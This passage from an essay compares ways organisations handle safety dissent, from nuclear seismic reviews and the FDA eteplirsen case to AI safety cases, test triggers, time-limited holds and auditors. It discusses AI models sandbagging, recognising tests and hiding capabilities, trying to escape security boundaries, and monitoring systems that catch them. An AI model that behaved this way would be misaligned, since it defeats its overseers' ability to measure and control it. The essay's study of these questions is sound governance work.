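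The NRC, the Department of Energy and the institute asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out why. In its 1997 report, NUREG/CR-6372, the committee concluded that much of the gap came from how the teams had consulted their experts, not from different knowledge of earthquakes. For example, one of Livermore's five ground-motion specialists favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others did. At some sites his answer alone raised the average considerably, which shows that averaging can unintentionally give one dissenter a great deal of influence.

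The committee's process gives experts separate jobs. Some supply data. Others act as proponents, each arguing for a particular model. A third group, the evaluators, must put aside any model they have championed and judge how well the evidence supports each one. They arrange the models in a logic tree, in which each branch is a possible answer to a disputed question, such as how large an earthquake a fault can produce, and they give each branch a weight between 0 and 1. Analysts then calculate the hazard along every path through the tree, which gives a spread of estimates. In the more demanding versions of the process, proponents defend their models at workshops in front of their rivals. A peer review panel follows the work from the start and states in writing whether the evaluators considered the defensible views and justified their weights.

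The NRC's 2018 guidance, NUREG-2213, calls for hazard studies to represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations, so experts don't have to agree on one. A view held by a single expert gets a branch in the study's logic tree if the evidence allows it, and no view gets extra weight for being popular.

Switzerland applied the most demanding version to its nuclear plants in a project called PEGASOS, which finished in 2004. The new hazard estimates were higher than the earlier ones. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, objected in a journal article that the method misused expert opinion and exaggerated the hazard. The objection is serious because a weight of 0.3 looks like a measurement but is only a judgement. But when specialists know little, a wide spread of estimates reflects their uncertainty accurately, and presenting a single number with confidence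 would have hidden the same judgements. PEGASOS didn't end the argument, but it helped to show which unknowns were worth studying, and the plant operators went on to pay for a follow-up project that gathered more data and refined the models.

SSHAC reduces noise because specialists examine and weight each dissenting view, however few people hold it. Whether a dissenter gets a veto depends on how the organisation uses the spread of estimates, since one alarming estimate can shift the mean but may leave the median unchanged. The process doesn't set an acceptable level of hazard, so an organisation still needs a limit such as the hold threshold described earlier.

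The 2023 forecasting exercise on AI risk had proponents but no evaluators, and eight weeks of argument hardly moved either camp. By SSHAC's standards, it would be unreasonable to expect people recruited for their strong opposing views to converge. It is harder to say whether a neutral team could assign defensible weights to their views. Seismologists can test their models on records of many small earthquakes, but AI researchers have much less evidence for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

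### A panel that has to answer in writing

The NRC's panels for differing professional opinions are an example of the second method. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, used a similar method in 2016 to decide a dispute over the drug eteplirsen. The agency's experts disagreed even though the law set a standard of evidence.

Eteplirsen is a drug for some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Patients with the disease make almost none of the protein dystrophin. The drug's maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, based its case for approval mainly on a trial in 12 boys. The FDA can grant accelerated approval if a drug changes a measurable marker in a way that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The marker for eteplirsen was dystrophin, and after about three and a half years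 of treatment the boys had on average about 0.9 per cent of the normal level. The central question was whether this small amount of dystrophin would help them.

In April 2016 outside advisers to the FDA voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval of eteplirsen. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, decided to approve it anyway. Ellis Unger, a senior review official, appealed through the agency's procedure for scientific disputes. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, chaired the board that considered his appeal, and she agreed with him that the evidence was too weak. But the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock. The FDA approved the drug that September and published the memoranda from the dispute.

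The phrase "reasonably likely" defined the question but not how much dystrophin was enough, much as "minimise" was open to dispute when applied to the 737 MAX's rudder cables. The law also favoured Unger by default, since Sarepta couldn't sell the drug without approval. He lost because Woodcock had the authority to approve the drug and the commissioner didn't overrule her.

As at the NRC, having to give reasons didn't guarantee a correct decision. But because the memoranda were published, a patient's family, a rival company or a foreign regulator could read both arguments, see exactly where the two sides disagreed, and form their own view. The European Medicines Agency recommended against the drug in 2018, so the decision evidently depended on who was judging as well as on the data.

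A duty to answer probably discourages weak objections, because a dissenter must produce an argument that specialists will scrutinize in public. Neither this duty nor a panel gives her a veto.

### Making the case for safety

A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer first sets out the objective, such as keeping the risk below a certain level. It then states the conditions under which the argument holds, argues that the system meets the objective, and attaches the evidence. Someone else reviews the document before it goes to the board or regulator that decides. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

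With this default, the engineers would not have had to prove, the night before the Challenger launch, that the shuttle was unsafe. It would also help the invented AI evaluator who thinks her company set a threshold in the wrong place. Under a frontier safety framework, she has to show that the threshold is wrong. In a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, the company has to show that it followed its framework and also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the threshold is safe enough.

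They sketch a case for a current model based on an "inability argument", that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The illustrative objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. No company could demonstrate that from experience, because it would need about 3 / 0.0000001 = 30 million years of operation without such an event to be 95 per cent confident that the risk is that low. The case therefore has to rest on tests and reasoning about what the model can do, and experts can dispute both.

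Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the main critic of safety cases, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She argued that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe instead. One example of the problem is Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the team preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must already be safe.

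Boeing made a similar mistake. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem new to the 737 MAX had worked well on a military tanker. The two versions differed in important ways, so the tanker's record was much weaker evidence than it appeared. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations can come to perform risk management as an end in itself, without checking whether it reduces risk.

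Supporters of safety cases can reply that a written argument gives critics specific claims to attack. If a case depends on five claims, a dissenter can show that the third is unsupported, and everyone can see how that affects the conclusion. Independent review is meant to counter the author's bias. A company can also follow Leveson's advice within the case by paying people to break it. OpenAI says it has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet or escape their security boundaries. A strong attacker's failed attempt is better evidence of safety than an engineer's assurance.

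There is little evidence on which side is right. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases have little empirical support, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. That opinion deserves some weight, but those who write safety cases for a living have a reason to think well of them. For AI in particular, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate as "nascent".

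OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases are an early attempt to put this into practice. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, and not a model's use inside the company or its release. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that one heading in the guidelines is "Dissents (pre-mortems)". In a pre-mortem, people imagine before a project starts that it has failed and work out why, which is close to what Leveson recommends. If the experiments on devil's advocates apply here, a pre-mortem may prompt less new thinking than an objection from someone who really expects failure.

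The guidelines also call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management. OpenAI announced stage-by-stage safety reviews in November. It wrote that its determinations in those reviews "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open whether disputed ones must be.

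Safety cases make vetoes more likely than the other methods do. If nobody knows how to show that a very capable model is safe, it stays on hold indefinitely under the presumption of danger. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this consequence. She wants her hypothetical government project to stick to the presumption, doubts that the project could write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model before training, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. The reviewer holds the veto, though, so a dissenter benefits from it only by persuading the reviewer that a claim is still unsettled.

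### A test both sides accept beforehand

People who disagree about a danger can sometimes agree on a test, as long as nobody knows the result yet. They write down what they will measure, who will measure it, which value counts as a failure and what the organisation will do if the model fails. Because they have agreed on these terms in advance, they can't reopen the question of what the result means once it arrives.

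Agreeing in advance on what will follow from a test result is easier than persuading anyone about the danger, and the disagreement itself can help. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model will fail a test for hidden abilities, and the evaluator thinks the chance is 60 per cent. Under a proposed rule, a failure would delay the release by three months, at a cost of $100 million. The manager expects the rule to cost $5 million on average (0.05 × $100 million), which he may think is a fair price for ending the argument. The evaluator can also accept the rule, because she thinks it will probably produce the delay she wants. If they tried to agree on the rule after a failed test, the manager would face the full $100 million cost and have a strong incentive to say the test was flawed.

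The company thresholds described earlier are triggers of this kind. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. The second requirement became relevant in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, and extended a stricter monitoring rule to every use of Astra involving tools. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

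Some of this would probably have happened without the threshold, because OpenAI was also reacting to the Hugging Face hack. But the company acted on the finding that Astra *might* have reached the level. Experts don't have to agree that a danger exists if the trigger applies whenever they can't rule it out, though such a trigger causes more false alarms.

Triggers cover only the dangers that someone has thought to name. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave some staff a model trained to work on its own for long periods. It failed in ways that existing evaluations hadn't captured, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The 2025 framework also listed sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, among risks for which OpenAI was still developing evaluations, so an employee who suspected it had no threshold to cite. OpenAI has since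 started to fill this gap. The September guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and specify results that would block a run. InfoCom reported that in OpenAI's later proposal for industry limits, the criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor a model.

The other weakness is that whoever wrote a trigger can usually withdraw it, as happened with the ductility test for the AP1000's wall. A company could guard against this by applying any change only to the next model, or by requiring the consent of someone outside the chain of command. Neither safeguard would stop a board determined to launch, but the board would have to break its own rule in writing.

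A trigger reduces noise because a test result, rather than an exchange of memos, decides the dispute. The veto then depends on a number instead of on people, which is an improvement only if the number tracks the danger.

### Holds that run out

The last method gives a dissenter a temporary halt before anyone rules on the hazard. In Hastings-Woodhouse's version, a worried engineer goes to one designated contact, who carries out the halt. Senior staff rotate through this role, and whoever holds it stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within the hour, the engineer might have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, it goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board then decides whether to end or extend the halt.

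Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea partly from stop-work authority, under which workers in construction and manufacturing may stop a job they think is dangerous. American law supports a narrower right. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. As she points out, that right lets one person decline the work but doesn't stop the project.

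She calls stop-work authority common and effective, but gives no figures for how often workers use it or how often they turn out to be right. Her firmer evidence comes from aviation, where studies of simulated and real flights found that accidents often followed failures of communication, particularly from junior crew to their seniors. This supports training people to speak up more than it supports giving them the power to halt work, which they may not use. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had authority to stop unsafe work in April 2010, but nobody used it in time to prevent the blowout that killed 11 of them.

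OpenAI's monitoring of its models is a faster and more mechanical example. Automated systems inspect what a model does and pass suspicious activity to staff. Help Net Security reported that if an alert suggests a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't need to decide whether the model is dangerous, because the activity stops if they still disagree when the time runs out.

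A hold is most useful when somebody has a plan for how to use it. When OpenAI saw new failures in its long-running model, it paused access, built evaluations from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

Managers worry about the opposite abuse, in which ten colleagues who each have the right to a one-day hold take turns and stop a project for ten days, in effect vetoing it. An organisation can prevent this by allowing only one hold per issue unless someone brings new evidence, much as the NRC rejects repeat filings. It can also require the dissenter to name the test or change that the hold is for. That requirement would filter out some vague fears, but it would also exclude a well-founded fear that nobody yet knows how to test.

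### Who gets to judge

A manager with a launch date to meet is a poor choice to assign the weights, review the safety case or extend the hold. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX cases, people raised concerns through the proper channels and the organisation followed its own process in overruling them. Another rule might not have helped, because the people applying the rules were under pressure to proceed.

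Barkett and colleagues propose a formal dissent process in which an AI company documents each safety objection, answers it in writing and escalates it outside the management chain that wants to ship. Safety staff should be able to delay a release without those managers overriding them. The evidence for this proposal comes only from disasters, so it can't show how many organisations with the same weaknesses avoided one. They acknowledge that their cases show how organisations drift towards failure, but not how often that drift ends in failure.

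Hastings-Woodhouse models her own dissent channel on the NRC's. Members of an internal audit team could sit on the panel, and a surrogate could argue for a dissenter who wants to stay anonymous. She puts a board of technical experts above the panel, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve a model at each checkpoint. For example, on a board of nine with a two-thirds rule, approval takes six votes, so any four members can block a model. Her design therefore lets a minority of qualified outsiders veto a model, which is easier to defend than giving a veto to anyone who files a dissent.

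Outside auditors would be further removed from the launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors with access to confidential material verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Much of that is compliance work, but the auditors would also interview staff, read governance records and choose their own measures, so they could find out whether a dissenter received a proper answer.

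Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The best current audits reach only the first. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important. Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that pay them. To counter this, Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a non-profit body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

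Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for a time. Under the agreement OpenAI signed in November 2026, Apollo Research is placing a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will assess four claims, including that people could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developers. The invented evaluator doubts almost exactly this claim. Apollo will publish two reports, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals weaken its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

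These terms are fairly good for finding things out. But thezvi complains that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. They also let Apollo report on a problem but not rule on what the company should do about it. METR has broader access at Anthropic, including office space and internal tools, though staff there are not supposed to share some categories of information, such as model architectures (the models' basic designs). According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had raised concerns about new architectures that might make AI systems harder to understand. If a similar dispute arose at Anthropic, METR might lack the information it needed.

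Nobody has yet given an outside body the job of deciding staff dissents at an AI company. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint safety standards body by early 2027. Such a body could at least keep a list of qualified people who don't work for the company involved in the dispute.

### One release, three endings

Take the evaluator who thinks her company's new model recognised its biological-weapons test and hid what it can do. Her managers think the test was sound. Suppose they never agree, and the company has decided not to release any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe within a year.

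With structured elicitation, a neutral team hears both sides and finds three defensible views. If the test was sound, the risk is 1 in 100,000, and the team gives this view a weight of 0.70. If the model held back a little, the risk is 1 in 1,000, with a weight of 0.25. If the evaluator is right, the risk is 1 in 20, with a weight of 0.05. The mean is

0.70 × 0.00001 + 0.25 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0028,

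or about 1 in 360. That is over the limit, and the company holds the model, even though the team thinks the evaluator is probably wrong. If the company had written its limit in terms of the median, the figure would have been 1 in 100,000 and the model would have gone on sale. With the mean, the result depends on whether her view deserves a weight above about 1.5 per cent, and no data can settle that. But the managers do learn that her branch accounts for about nine tenths of the estimated risk, so they know which question to spend money on.

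Under a safety case, the managers have to argue that the model can't help a novice build a weapon. Their argument needs three claims: the model scored low, the testers tried hard to draw out its abilities, and the model didn't deliberately underperform. The evaluator disputes the third claim. The managers respond by having outside testers retrain a copy of the model to score as high as it can, and its score doesn't rise. The evaluator replies that a model able to recognise a test might resist the retraining too. The reviewer can't refute her, so the claim remains unproven and the model's status doesn't change.

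A safety case applies only to a stated use, so the managers could still propose releasing the model to just a few hundred vetted laboratories. The new argument would depend more on the vetting, which a reviewer can inspect, and less on whether the model is hiding something. The reviewer might also decide that no evidence could ever satisfy the evaluator and that such an objection shouldn't count. The outcome would then depend on how much doubt the reviewer will accept, which the company should have specified beforehand.

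With time-limited holds, the evaluator stops the release for a day on her own authority. The head of safety extends the hold by two weeks for the retraining test, and the board adds six weeks so that outside testers can try other methods. After 57 days the results are still ambiguous, so the hold lapses, the model goes on sale and her objection stays on file. The board would have to vote to delay the release further and accept responsibility for the cost.

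The mean and the safety case stopped the general release, while the expiring hold allowed it, even though the evidence was much the same each time. A company therefore has to choose its default based on which mistake it could undo. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model when trouble appears, although it can't take back help the model has already given. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), it can't withdraw anything, and a hold that lapses after 57 days becomes much harder to justify.
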